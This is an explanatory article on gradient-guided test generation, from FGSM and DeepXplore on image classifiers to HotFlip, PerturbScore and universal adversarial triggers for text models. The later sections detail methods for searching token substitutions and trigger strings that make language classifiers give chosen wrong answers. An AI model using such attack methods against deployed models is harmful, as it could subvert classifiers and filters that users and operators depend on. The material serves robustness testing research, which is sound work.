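# Gradient-Guided Test Generation: From Image Classifiers to Language Models

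## How gradients generate tests for image classifiers

Gradient-guided test generation is a family of methods that find inputs on which a neural network gives wrong answers. The tester starts from an input that the network handles well, uses the network's gradients to work out which small changes would affect its output most, makes those changes and checks the new output. Researchers first developed these methods for image classifiers, which take a picture and return a probability for each class on a fixed list (such as "car", "face" or the digits 0 to 9). Later work has tried to adapt them to language models.

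Testers usually measure a classifier's error rate on labelled images held out from training. This gives a fair estimate of the error rate on similar images, but it is a poor guide to rare cases, and enlarging the test set is laborious because a person has to label every added image. Test generation instead creates new inputs by changing existing ones. Testers call the original input the *seed* and the change the *perturbation*.

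### The input gradient

A trained network is a long chain of sums and simple functions with fixed numbers in it, the weights. Training finds the weights by gradient descent: a program computes how the network's cost, a measure of how wrong its output is, would respond to a small change in each weight, and then shifts the weights to lower the cost. Test generation uses the same calculation with the roles exchanged. The weights θ stay fixed and the picture x varies. Let y be any number that the network computes from x, such as the probability of "car" or the output of a single neuron (one computing unit) somewhere in the middle. The *input gradient* is then

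```
G = ∂y/∂x
```

and it has one entry for each number in the picture, so 784 entries for a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels. An entry of 3 means that raising that pixel by 0.001 raises y by about 0.003 if everything else stays put. Together the entries give the direction in which changing the picture raises y fastest.

A program computes all the entries in one backward pass, applying the chain rule layer by layer from y down to the pixels. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports that computing a prediction and its gradient for VGG-16, a large classifier of the time, takes about 120 milliseconds on one graphics card, while training the network on the same card takes up to seven days. The calculation requires the network's weights, so this is white-box testing, unlike black-box testing, where the tester sees only the outputs.

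### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest use of the input gradient comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Write J(θ, x, y) for the cost when the correct label of x is y. The *fast gradient sign method* takes one step:

```
x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))
```

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss is linear near x, no other perturbation that moves each pixel by at most ε raises it more.

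Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that a change too small to see can overturn a classification because its small effects across many pixels add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x, and each pixel value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with weights of average size 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the score rises by about 10.5. If the score is a log-odds, as in logistic regression, the odds grow more than 30,000-fold. Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, since its upward and downward pushes cancel on average. Real networks are not weighted sums, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easy to train, so the argument carries over well enough for the method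 to work.

A test is valid only if the change leaves the correct answer the same. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this holds for changes too small for the image format to record. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, and a classifier should not change its answer when every pixel has moved by less than that. Their demonstration on GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, used an ε of 0.007, which matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers.

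They measured their error rates with larger steps. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they used an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple one-layer classifier misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed test pictures, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is plainly visible, so the storage argument no longer applies. They instead argued that each MNIST pixel roughly means "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. That is a good defence for digits, but a tester would have to establish it again for another data set.

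An *adversarial example* is a perturbed input that the model gets wrong even though the correct answer has not changed. The one-step method finds many of these quickly but does not search for the smallest change that causes an error. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a refinement by Kurakin and colleagues that takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the total change at the same ε. This gives better results, and the later testing tools also take small gradient steps.

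### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues thought adversarial examples had two drawbacks as a testing method. A person had to check the label after any visible change, so the method was limited to invisible changes. It also did not steer tests towards parts of the network that earlier tests had left inactive. They built DeepXplore at Columbia and Lehigh universities to address both problems.

The worry about idle parts comes from ordinary software testing, where engineers track *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. A bug in a line that no test runs will go unnoticed. Code coverage is useless for a neural network, because any input at all runs all the code: ten random inputs gave 100% code coverage for each of the networks in the DeepXplore experiments. What the network has learned sits in the weights. So Pei and colleagues counted neurons instead. A neuron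 is *active* on an input if its output exceeds a chosen threshold t, and the *neuron coverage* of a test set T is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

```
NCov(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|
```

Here N is the set of all neurons. (The formula as printed in the paper has "for all x", but the prose and the experiments use "at least one".)

In a toy network with eight neurons and a threshold of 0, a photograph of a red car that activates five neurons has a coverage of 5/8 = 0.625. A second photograph that activates the same five adds nothing, but one that activates four of them and one new neuron raises the pair's coverage to 6/8 = 0.75. In the paper's example, some neurons respond to noses and others to the colour red. Few photographs would activate both kinds at once, so if the network mistakes a clown for a car, random testing will probably never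 reveal the error.

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing and dated its beginning to 2017, the year DeepXplore appeared. They still list the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Applying the method to text has raised further doubts.

### DeepXplore step by step

To avoid labelling, DeepXplore borrows *differential testing* from software engineering, in which testers run several programs that should do the same job on the same input and investigate any differences in their outputs. DeepXplore uses the other networks as the *test oracle*, which is whatever decides whether an output is correct.

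1. Take a seed x that all the networks put in the same class c. Nobody needs to have labelled it.
2. Choose one network j at random. The search will try to push this network away from c while the others stay.
3. Pick a neuron n that no test so far has activated.
4. Compute the input gradient of a joint objective, in which F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c and f_n(x) is the output of the chosen neuron:

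```
obj(x) = Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ1 · F_j(x)[c] + λ2 · f_n(x)
```

5. Correct the gradient so that the next picture remains realistic, then move: x ← x + s · gradient, where s is the step size.
6. If network j now disagrees with the others, save the picture as a test, record which neurons it activated and go to the next seed. Otherwise pick an inactive neuron again and take another step.

The whole run ends when the test set reaches the coverage that the tester asked for.

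In a hypothetical example, three networks classify pictures as cars or faces, and they give a seed image "car" probabilities of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.91. With the third as network j and λ1 = 1, the first two terms of the objective sum to 0.90 + 0.88 − 0.91 = 0.87. After some steps the probabilities are 0.80, 0.76 and 0.35, and the sum has risen to 1.21. The search stops because the third network now answers "face" while the other two still answer "car". A larger λ1 gives more weight to lowering network j's "car" probability relative to keeping the others high. The λ2 term steers the search toward inputs that activate unused neurons, so that it does not keep finding the same weakness.

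Step 5 contains most of the method's knowledge about pictures. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, and DeepXplore also offers three kinds of change, each imitating something that happens to cameras. The *lighting* rule raises or lowers all pixels by the same amount. The *occlusion* rule changes only the pixels inside one small rectangle, as if something blocked part of the lens. The third rule lets several tiny patches darken but not lighten, like specks of dirt.

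Unlike the fast gradient sign method, which preserves the label by keeping changes small, these rules allow visible changes but restrict them to kinds that preserve the label. The rules also discard much of the gradient. Under the lighting rule, the program averages the gradient's thousands of entries and uses only the sign of the average to choose whether to lighten or darken the image at each step. Pei and colleagues used the lighting rule alone for most of their experiments on pictures.

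### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five data sets, with about 132,000 neurons in total. Two of the data sets contain features of possibly malicious files. Most of these features are counts or yes-or-no flags, which needed special rules. For each network, the researchers drew 2,000 seeds at random from the test set and counted the resulting inputs on which the networks disagreed.

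| Data | Networks | Neurons in each | Differences found from 2,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 52; 148; 268 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 14,888; 16,168; 94,059 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Udacity (driving video) | three versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,560; 1,560; 844 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| Contagio/VirusTotal (PDF files) | three malware detectors | 402; 602; 802 | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
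| Drebin (Android apps) | three malware detectors | 402; 102; 212 | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

The system produced a test within a second on average on a laptop. In the best-known example, one DAVE-2 network steers left on a frame of driving video where the road bends left, but steers right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy of the frame.

With equal numbers of inputs, DeepXplore's tests covered on average 34.4% more neurons than random pictures from the test set and 33.2% more than adversarial examples made by the fast gradient sign method. This is as expected, since DeepXplore uses gradients to activate inactive neurons and the other two methods do not. The paper gives weaker evidence that the extra coverage is useful. In three runs on MNIST, Pei and colleagues compared results with the coverage term (λ2 = 1) and without it (λ2 = 0). The term raised coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage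 points and reduced the number of differences found, from 871 to 776 in the first run. It also made the tests more "diverse", which the paper measures as the average distance between a test and its own seed. That distance rose from 237.9 to 283.3 in the first run, but a set of tests can score high on this measure while closely resembling one another.

Retraining gave more direct evidence that the generated tests were useful. The team added 100 generated digits, labeled by the networks' majority vote, to the training data of each LeNet network and trained for five more rounds. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than with the same number of random or adversarial pictures, so the majority labels cannot have been very wrong, at least for digits.

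These 2017 results are for networks that are small by present standards, and they matter here mainly for the procedure they established. The shorter account of *DeepXplore* in *Communications of the ACM* adds that the method can find errors, but finding none does not guarantee that none exist. The same limit applies to any search of this kind.

### Three assumptions about pictures

DeepXplore relies on three assumptions that hold, or nearly hold, for images: pixels can change by tiny amounts, such changes don't alter the image's label, and disagreement between networks signals an error.

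The safest of the three is that pixels can change by tiny amounts. A stored pixel takes one of 256 values, a nearly continuous scale, so rounding to the nearest value after a step along the gradient changes the result only slightly. The midpoint between two pictures is also a picture, though it is sometimes blurry.

The changes are less certain to keep the label once they add up to something visible. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, checked tests from DeepXplore and two later tools, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. They trained a variational autoencoder, another kind of network, to estimate how likely a picture is to come from the same source as the training data, and counted a test as invalid if the estimate fell below a threshold. On average, 42% of the tests were invalid. For DeepXplore on MNIST, the result depended heavily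 on the rule in step 5. More than 90% of tests were invalid with occlusion by a single rectangle, and less than 1% with specks of dirt. With lighting changes, the figure was 94% for one network, 63% for another and under 1% for the remaining two.

Dola and colleagues set the threshold by having the autoencoder distinguish digits from pictures of clothing, which it did almost perfectly. But a digit with a grey bar across it may be unlike anything in the training data and still be an obvious 7 to a person. The 42% therefore measures difference from the training data, and some of the unusual pictures are probably fair tests. Still, a developer reviewing hundreds of failures will want to know which ones resemble inputs the network will receive. To address this, Dola and colleagues added the autoencoder's estimate to DeepXplore's objective as another term to maximize. On MNIST this produced 5.6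 times as many valid tests, by the autoencoder's standard.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites a human assessment by Riccio and Tonella, in which error-causing artificial inputs were more often invalid when the network under test was good. This is probably because a good network still classifies mildly changed images correctly, so the search has to change them more to cause an error. If so, a larger share of these inputs will be invalid as networks improve.

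The assumption about disagreement can fail in two ways. If all the networks make the same mistake, DeepXplore misses it. Pei and colleagues thought this unlikely for networks that different teams had built and trained separately, but networks trained on the same data may well share its faults. The networks can also disagree without any of them being at fault, if the picture has become ambiguous. The search also needs networks that differ from each other. With two copies of LeNet-1 whose training sets differed by one picture out of 60,000, it found no disagreement in 1,000 steps. When 10,000 pictures differed, it needed 257 steps on average.

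*DLFuzz* (2018) removed the need for a second network by comparing a network's answer on the perturbed picture with its answer on the seed. This comparison relies more heavily on the label assumption, because a changed answer is an error only if the right answer has not changed. Its developers reported over four times as many adversarial examples as DeepXplore from the same inputs, with perturbations 90% smaller. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) generate tests without using the gradient. They compress the seed into a short code, shift the code towards that of a picture from another class and expand the result into a new picture. They use both oracles, disagreement between two networks and a changed answer from one, but treat a changed answer as a sign of instability, not necessarily an error.

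### Tokens, embeddings and perplexity

A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, each of which is a word, part of a word or a single character. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of tokens or more. A common word such as "house" is usually one token, while a rare word may be split into several. Each token has a number that only identifies it, so tokens 5,000 and 5,001 may be unrelated, whereas pixels of brightness 100 and 101 are nearly the same.

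The model first looks up each token of the text in the *embedding table*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called the token's *embedding*, and the model computes with these embeddings from then on. Training sets the numbers in the table along with all the other weights, and tokens that people use in similar ways tend to end up with similar embeddings. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each row has 1,000 numbers, the embeddings are 50,000 points in a 1,000-dimensional space. Nearly all points in that space don't correspond to any token.

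From the embeddings the model computes a score z_v for every token v in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

```
p(v | text so far) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)
```

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. After "The cat sat on the", the token "mat" might get a probability of 0.3 and "carburettor" almost nothing. The model generates text by picking a token according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating the calculation. Text classifiers, such as those that sort film reviews into positive and negative, also start from an embedding table, but their output covers only a short list of classes, as an image classifier's does.

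The next-token probabilities also give a measure of how unexpected a language model finds an existing text. For a text of N tokens t₁ to t_N, the *perplexity* is

```
PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )
```

which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4: on average the model was as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely tokens each time. Now replace the third token with one to which the model gives only 1/2,048, and leave the other probabilities alone for simplicity. The perplexity rises to 16. Testers use such jumps to catch edits that have spoiled a sentence. But "The film was good" and "The film was bad" can have nearly the same perplexity.

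## Why the same procedure fails on sentences

The fast gradient sign method and its refinements all work on one problem. Given a seed x with correct label y, they look for an input x′ that raises the cost as far as possible while staying close to the seed:

```
maximize J(θ, x′, y)   subject to   ρ(x, x′) ≤ ε
```

For pictures, the distance ρ can be the largest change in any pixel. The program uses the gradient to decide how to change the picture, and the limit on ρ gives the tester reason to believe that the label still holds. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, give two reasons why this formulation does not apply directly to text. Text is discrete, so a program cannot follow a gradient through it. The distance ρ is also hard to define for text, because readers notice any change of wording and the obvious distances between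 texts do not measure meaning.

### A gradient step lands between tokens

If we treat the embeddings as a language model's input, the program can compute a gradient and take a step, just as with pixels. But the step almost always ends between token embeddings, so the program has to round to the nearest one to get text back. Rounding a pixel changes it by at most half a brightness level. Token embeddings are much further apart, so rounding either undoes the step or replaces it with a far larger one.

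In an invented example with two-dimensional embeddings, "good" is (1, 0), "bad" is (1, −0.8) and "fine" is (0.4, 0.9). The seed is "The film was good", its correct label is positive, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of "good" points along (0, −1).

| Step size | Point reached | Distance to "good" | Distance to "bad" | Distance to "fine" | Nearest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
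| 0.3 | (1, −0.3) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.34 | good |
| 0.5 | (1, −0.5) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.52 | bad |
| 2.0 | (1, −2.0) | 2.00 | 1.20 | 2.96 | bad |

A step of 0.3 returns the seed unchanged, so it produces no test. A step of 0.5 gives "The film was bad". The classifier now answers "negative", which is correct because the true label has changed too. If the tester counts every changed answer as an error, this is a *false alarm*, a reported failure in which the input was invalid or the model's answer was acceptable. The sentence changes at a step of 0.4, halfway between the two words, and no step size gives a useful test. "The film was fine" might have been a useful test, but it lies in the opposite direction.

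This failure is systematic, because a classifier that has learned what makes a review negative tends to have a gradient at "good" that points towards negative words. The more accurate the classifier is, the more often following the steepest direction changes the review's correct label. Later methods either use the gradient to rank actual tokens or replace the choice among tokens with continuously adjustable numbers. Both address the problem of rounding to an actual token, but neither guarantees that the new word keeps the label the same.

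### Readers see every change

Goodfellow and colleagues could argue that an image classifier should ignore changes too small for the file format to record, but this argument doesn't apply to text, because a text file stores every character exactly. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out that people can miss many tiny changes to an image, while all changes to text are perceptible. In *Generating Textual Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Models*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) add that a spelling or grammar checker in front of the model may catch or even correct the edit, so that the test never reaches the model.

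A visible change can still be harmless, as with DeepXplore's darker road scenes. A review that calls the acting "horrific" instead of "terrible" is just as negative. In a study by Alzantot and colleagues, volunteers compared original reviews with altered ones on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, so readers noticed the edits but didn't find the texts very different. Because the edits are noticeable, the tester can't argue that nobody could have seen them. The tester has to argue that the meaning hasn't changed, and that requires some way to measure meaning.

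### Distance does not track meaning

The simplest distance between two texts is the *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. Counted in words, the seed "The film was good" is one edit from "The film was not good", which reverses the label, and four edits from "I enjoyed this movie", which keeps it. A limit of one edit would therefore allow the reversal and exclude the paraphrase.

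Distance between embeddings works better on average, but it reflects how people use words, and people use "good" and "bad" in much the same way. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) listed the nearest neighbours of "good" in a film-review classifier that had first been trained as a language model. The three nearest were "great", "decent" and "bad", in that order, and "fine" was sixth. As in the invented table, "bad" was closer to "good" than "fine" was. The researchers' explanation is that both adjectives can describe the same nouns, so a model trained to predict words tends to place them close together.

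Representing a whole sentence by a single vector doesn't remove the problem. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, discuss a chatbot that must recognize when a user asks whether it is human, as in "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" When they asked a language model to rephrase this, it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about the chatbot's identity. If the vectors for the two sentences fall in the same small region, a classifier that gives the whole region one label will be wrong about one of them.

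### Why discrete Android features were manageable

Discrete inputs alone don't make the method fail. In Drebin, the Android data set in the DeepXplore experiments, each feature is 0 or 1. An app either requests access to the camera or doesn't, so there is no small step here either. DeepXplore still found a disagreement from every seed.

It could do so because Pei and colleagues had a simple rule for harmless changes. DeepXplore altered only features from the app's manifest, the file where an app declares things like the permissions it needs, and left the program code alone. It also only added features, since an app that loses a permission may stop working. After computing the gradient, the tool switched on features that were off and had a positive gradient. Suppose four manifest features have values 0, 0, 0 and 1 and gradients 0.8, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.9. The tool may switch on the first and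 the third. Switching off the fourth would also follow the gradient, but the tool cannot remove features.

Malware that requests one more permission is still malware, whatever else its manifest contains. The program can therefore judge each addition separately, and the tester can set the rule once for the whole data set. Sentences have no such rule. Allowing only additions would still let the program add "not", which can reverse a sentence's meaning. A list of approved replacements is not much better, because whether a word fits depends on the words around it. For example, "fine" can replace "good" in "The acting was good" but not in "a good deal of money". Even a more favourable word can reverse the verdict. Replacing "good" with "better" turns the complaint "The ending could not have been good" into high praise.

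### Perturbing the embeddings directly

If rounding causes so much trouble, one can leave it out and feed the perturbed embeddings straight to the model. Miyato and colleagues did this during training. They joined the embeddings of a text into one long vector s, computed the gradient g of the cost with respect to s, and added a perturbation of fixed length ε:

```
r = ε · g / ‖g‖
```

They then trained the classifier to give the correct label on s + r as well as on s. On IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, this lowered the test error from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random perturbations of the embeddings lowered it only to 7.20%, so the direction of the gradient mattered. Training also moved "bad" from the third-nearest neighbour of "good" to the 19th.

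These gains are in training. Miyato and colleagues offered the method only as a way to make the classifier more stable, because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. For a tester, the same calculation measures *sensitivity*, or how much the output changes when the embeddings move a given distance in the worst direction. This can reveal that a model is unstable around a particular text, but it does not produce a sentence that a user could type, so a developer has nothing to read and judge to be an error.

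Perturbations of the same length may also not be comparable between models. Doubling every embedding and halving the weights applied to them would leave the model's outputs unchanged for every text, but would halve the effect of a perturbation of length ε at that layer. Miyato and colleagues normalized the embeddings because a model could otherwise learn to make the perturbations insignificant by enlarging its embeddings.

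The same gap weakens positive results such as those from formal verification, which tries to prove that a network gives the same class to every point in a region, for example every point within ε of a known sentence. Casadio and colleagues note that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in such regions correspond to valid sentences. Smaller regions are easier to verify, but they contain fewer new sentences. The team got better results by generating variants of a sentence, embedding them and drawing a box around the resulting points. These boxes were easier to verify than the geometric regions and covered more unseen sentences. Better size and better shape both contributed to the improvement, and the knowledge about meaning came from the variants.

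### PerturbScore

In *PerturbScore*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) tried to relate word edits to embedding perturbations by comparing their effects on the model. One example shows why they wanted a new measure. BERT, a language model they had further trained to sort news by topic, classified a report on recalled laptop batteries as science and technology with 100% confidence. They then used TextFooler, a tool that substitutes near-synonyms to mislead a classifier. Its five replacements changed the answer to business, at 81%. After five random replacements, the answer was still science and technology, at 90%. The edit distance was 5 both times, and two automatic measures of similarity in meaning were also almost equal, even though only TextFooler's edits changed the answer.

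Their method assigns each edit the size of an embedding perturbation with the same effect:

1. Replace some words in a text S to get S′, and compute how far the model's output f moves:

```
Γ = ‖f(S′) − f(S)‖ / (‖f(S′)‖ · ‖f(S)‖)
```

2. Return to the embeddings of S and search for a perturbation of length at most ε that moves the output equally far by the same formula. Start from ε = 0 and raise it in steps of 0.01, taking up to 15 gradient steps for each value.
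3. Stop when the two shifts differ by less than 0.005 and record ε. If the embedding perturbation overshoots by a wide margin, discard the pair.

Li and colleagues did this for film reviews and news reports, with random replacements and with TextFooler. They used an ordinary BERT classifier and one trained with FreeLB, which, like Miyato's method, perturbs embeddings during training. Each of the eight combinations gave more than 8,000 matched pairs, after the search discarded 8% to 25% of the edits. For ordinary BERT on film reviews, about 90% of the random edits matched an ε of 0.2 or less, although they replaced up to 30 words, so a short move in the worst direction can change the output as much as many random replacements.

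The researchers then trained another network, the PerturbScorer, to predict ε from the text and its replacements. They measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities put all edits in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation with ε was 0.84 to 0.95 for the PerturbScorer's predictions, 0.58 to 0.68 for edit distance, and 0.60 to 0.77 for the two similarity measures.

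This comparison favours the PerturbScorer, the only one of the four trained on values of ε. The researchers also made several edits of each text and split the data by pairs, so different edits of one review may be in both the training set and the test set. When they trained the network on news and tested it on film reviews, the correlation fell to 0.64, about the same as for edit distance (0.635). Training on both kinds of text brought it back to 0.90. The network can evidently learn the relation for texts like those it has seen, but there is little evidence that it learns a general scale for edits.

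PerturbScore also works in the wrong direction for test generation. It starts with a text edit and finds the size of a matching embedding perturbation, but a tester who has found a damaging perturbation needs the matching text, which may not exist. Li and colleagues acknowledge that perturbations with similar effects can differ in nature. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) similarly notes that two perturbations can change a language model's generated text by similar amounts while disrupting different internal components.

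### Does robustness to embedding perturbations carry over to text?

Embedding perturbations would still be useful if a model's resistance to them predicted its resistance to real edits, because a measurement that takes little compute could then replace part of the search over texts. In PerturbScore, the BERT classifiers trained with FreeLB changed their outputs less under both kinds of perturbation, which offers some support for this. But the text edits included random replacements, some of which may well have changed the correct answer, and in those cases a steady output is not desirable.

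*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model with public weights. The researchers took one gradient step in embedding space, with a total length of at most 0.1, and looked up the nearest token at each position. Across six tasks, every position rounded back to its original token, as it did with the step of 0.3 in the invented example. Yet in one experiment, an embedding attack lowered the average score of a model that had learned the six tasks in succession from 53.2 points to 32.3. Much of a model's measured weakness in embedding space may therefore involve inputs that no text can produce.

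Liu and colleagues also found that training on perturbed embeddings raised the average score under attack from 37.5 to 43.2. That average covers four attacks on embeddings and one on text, in which a program swapped in synonyms and typing errors. The average could have risen even if the model had become no better at handling text edits, so it doesn't show whether the training protects against them.

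Theory has not closed the gap either. The thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives one necessary and one sufficient condition connecting a model's local sensitivity with its overall robustness, but it treats inputs as sequences of tokens, not as arbitrary points in embedding space. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from embeddings. It gives an approximate limit on how much performance can fall when embeddings move within a small radius, and applies this to pairs of tokens that lie close together. The paper describes the analysis as heuristic and as mainly covering swaps between words of similar meaning, since other edits can exceed the radius. However, tokens that lie close together can still differ in meaning. If "bad" lies within the radius around "good", a model that gives the same answer for both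 is stable but wrong about at least one of them.

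## Using gradients to choose word replacements

A program can avoid rounding by considering only replacements of one token with another. It uses the gradient to estimate how much each replacement would raise the loss, then runs the model only on the few with the highest estimates. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method for text classifiers, and many later searches over text build on it.

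### HotFlip's score

Let e(x_i) be the embedding of the token at position i, and let g be the gradient of the loss J with respect to that embedding. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its value at the point plus the slope times the distance moved. Replacing x_i by another token w moves the embedding by e(w) − e(x_i), so

```
J(text with w at position i) ≈ J(text) + g · (e(w) − e(x_i))

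score(i, w) = g · (e(w) − e(x_i))
```

The score is the estimated gain in loss. Since e(w) is itself a row of the embedding table, the program has nothing to round.

Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the same quantity in another form. They represented each character as a *one-hot vector*, which has a 1 in the entry for that character and 0 everywhere else. Replacing a with b lowers entry a by 1 and raises entry b by 1, so the estimated gain is the derivative for b minus the derivative for a. Looking up an embedding means multiplying the one-hot vector by the embedding table, so by the chain rule the derivative for b is g · e(b), and the two forms are equal.

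With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token text has almost a million possible single-token replacements. Measuring the actual effect of each one would take a separate run of the model. Estimating all the effects from gradients takes one forward pass, one backward pass and a multiplication of the embedding table by the gradients.

### The search loop

1. Run the model on the current text and compute the gradient at every position.
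2. Score every replacement at every position.
3. Remove replacements that break the tester's rules, for example those that change an adjective into a noun.
4. Run the model on the k best remaining texts to get their true losses.
5. Keep the text with the highest true loss, provided it beats the current one.
6. Start again from the new text, until the model's answer changes or the program has used up its budget of edits.

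Suppose a classifier gives "The film was good" a 90% probability of being positive, and the gradient at "good" is (0.5, −1.0). This invented example has three candidates:

| Replacement | e(w) − e("good") | Score | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | (0.2, −0.9) | 0.10 + 0.90 = 1.0 | not measured |
| decent | (−0.4, −0.6) | −0.20 + 0.60 = 0.4 | 0.1 |
| solid | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.2 | 0.3 |

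"The film was table" has the highest score, but it is nonsense. A rule that only adjectives may replace adjectives removes it. "Decent" then scores higher than "solid", although "solid" has the larger true gain. With k = 1, the program would run only "decent" and get a gain of 0.1. With k = 2, it also runs "solid", which lowers the probability of "positive" from 90% to about 67%. The answer is still "positive", so the program starts from "The film was solid" and looks for a second edit.

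This is a *greedy* search, which keeps one text after each round. A *beam search* keeps the b best texts and extends all of them, so it can keep an edit that isn't the best on its own but works well with a later one. The original HotFlip left out step 4 and ranked sequences of edits by the sum of their estimated gains. For r edits, HotFlip needs about b·r forward passes and as many backward passes, or 50 of each with b = 10 and r = 5. Testing every possible edit in the same search would take about 700,000 forward passes for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70.

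Some versions pick a random position in each round and score replacements only there. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) points out that this search can get stuck if it returns to a position where it has already tried all the promising candidates. Ranking candidates from all positions together avoids this.

### HotFlip on characters and words

Ebrahimi and colleagues first tested a classifier that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The program could replace, insert or delete characters, changing up to 10% of the article. It could not turn one known word into another, because a misspelling is less likely to change the meaning. With a beam of 10, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when success required the classifier to have at least 90% confidence in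 the wrong answer. When 50% confidence was enough, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average.

In one article about the 100th birthday of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's prediction from world news, with only 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95%. In another article, changing "opposition" to "oBposition" switched the prediction from world news, with 75% confidence, to business, with 94%.

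These tests are mostly valid. Crowd workers sorted 600 articles, half of which the program had altered successfully, and their median accuracy was 87.49% on clean articles and 85.71% on altered ones. The alterations affect the classifier more because it builds a representation of each word from its letters, and one wrong letter can move that representation close to that of a different word. Its representation of "loral", for example, was closest to that of "moral", and "local" was not among the five nearest.

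The team also retrained the classifier in several ways and attacked each version with HotFlip's character replacements:

| Training | Error on clean articles | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character edits | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With perturbed character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip's edits | 7.65% | 69.32% |

The third row adapts the training method of Miyato and colleagues. Resistance to embedding perturbations carried over only partly to text here. The comparison favours the classifier in the last row because it was trained on the same kind of edit used to test it.

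Fooling a classifier by replacing whole words was much harder. For a classifier of film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a replacement only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction). They also excluded different forms of the same word and very common words such as "the". Under these rules, one or two replacements produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right.

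Some of the 41 are good tests. One negative review says that "Enigma" is a good name for a film so "deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier call the review positive, although the praise is still only for the title. Another edit changed "exudes none of the charm" to "infuses none of the charm", which passes all the rules but isn't correct English. The low yield could mean that the classifier handles near-synonyms well or that the rules exclude too many fair tests, but the experiment can't show which. Later tools use other synonym filters, often without gradients.

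### Universal triggers

HotFlip makes a separate edit for each seed. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, instead looked for one short string, a *trigger*, that produces a chosen wrong answer when placed in front of any input. They minimized the average loss for the wrong answer ỹ over many inputs t:

```
minimize over triggers:  average over t of  L(ỹ, f(trigger + t))
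```

The search starts from a string such as "the the the". It averages the gradient at each trigger position over a batch of inputs and picks the candidates with the lowest scores, since the aim is now to reduce a loss. It then works through the positions from left to right, for example trying the 20 best candidates at each one and keeping the five triggers with the lowest true loss. Wallace and colleagues also tried taking a small gradient step and rounding to the nearest token, but ranking real tokens converged faster.

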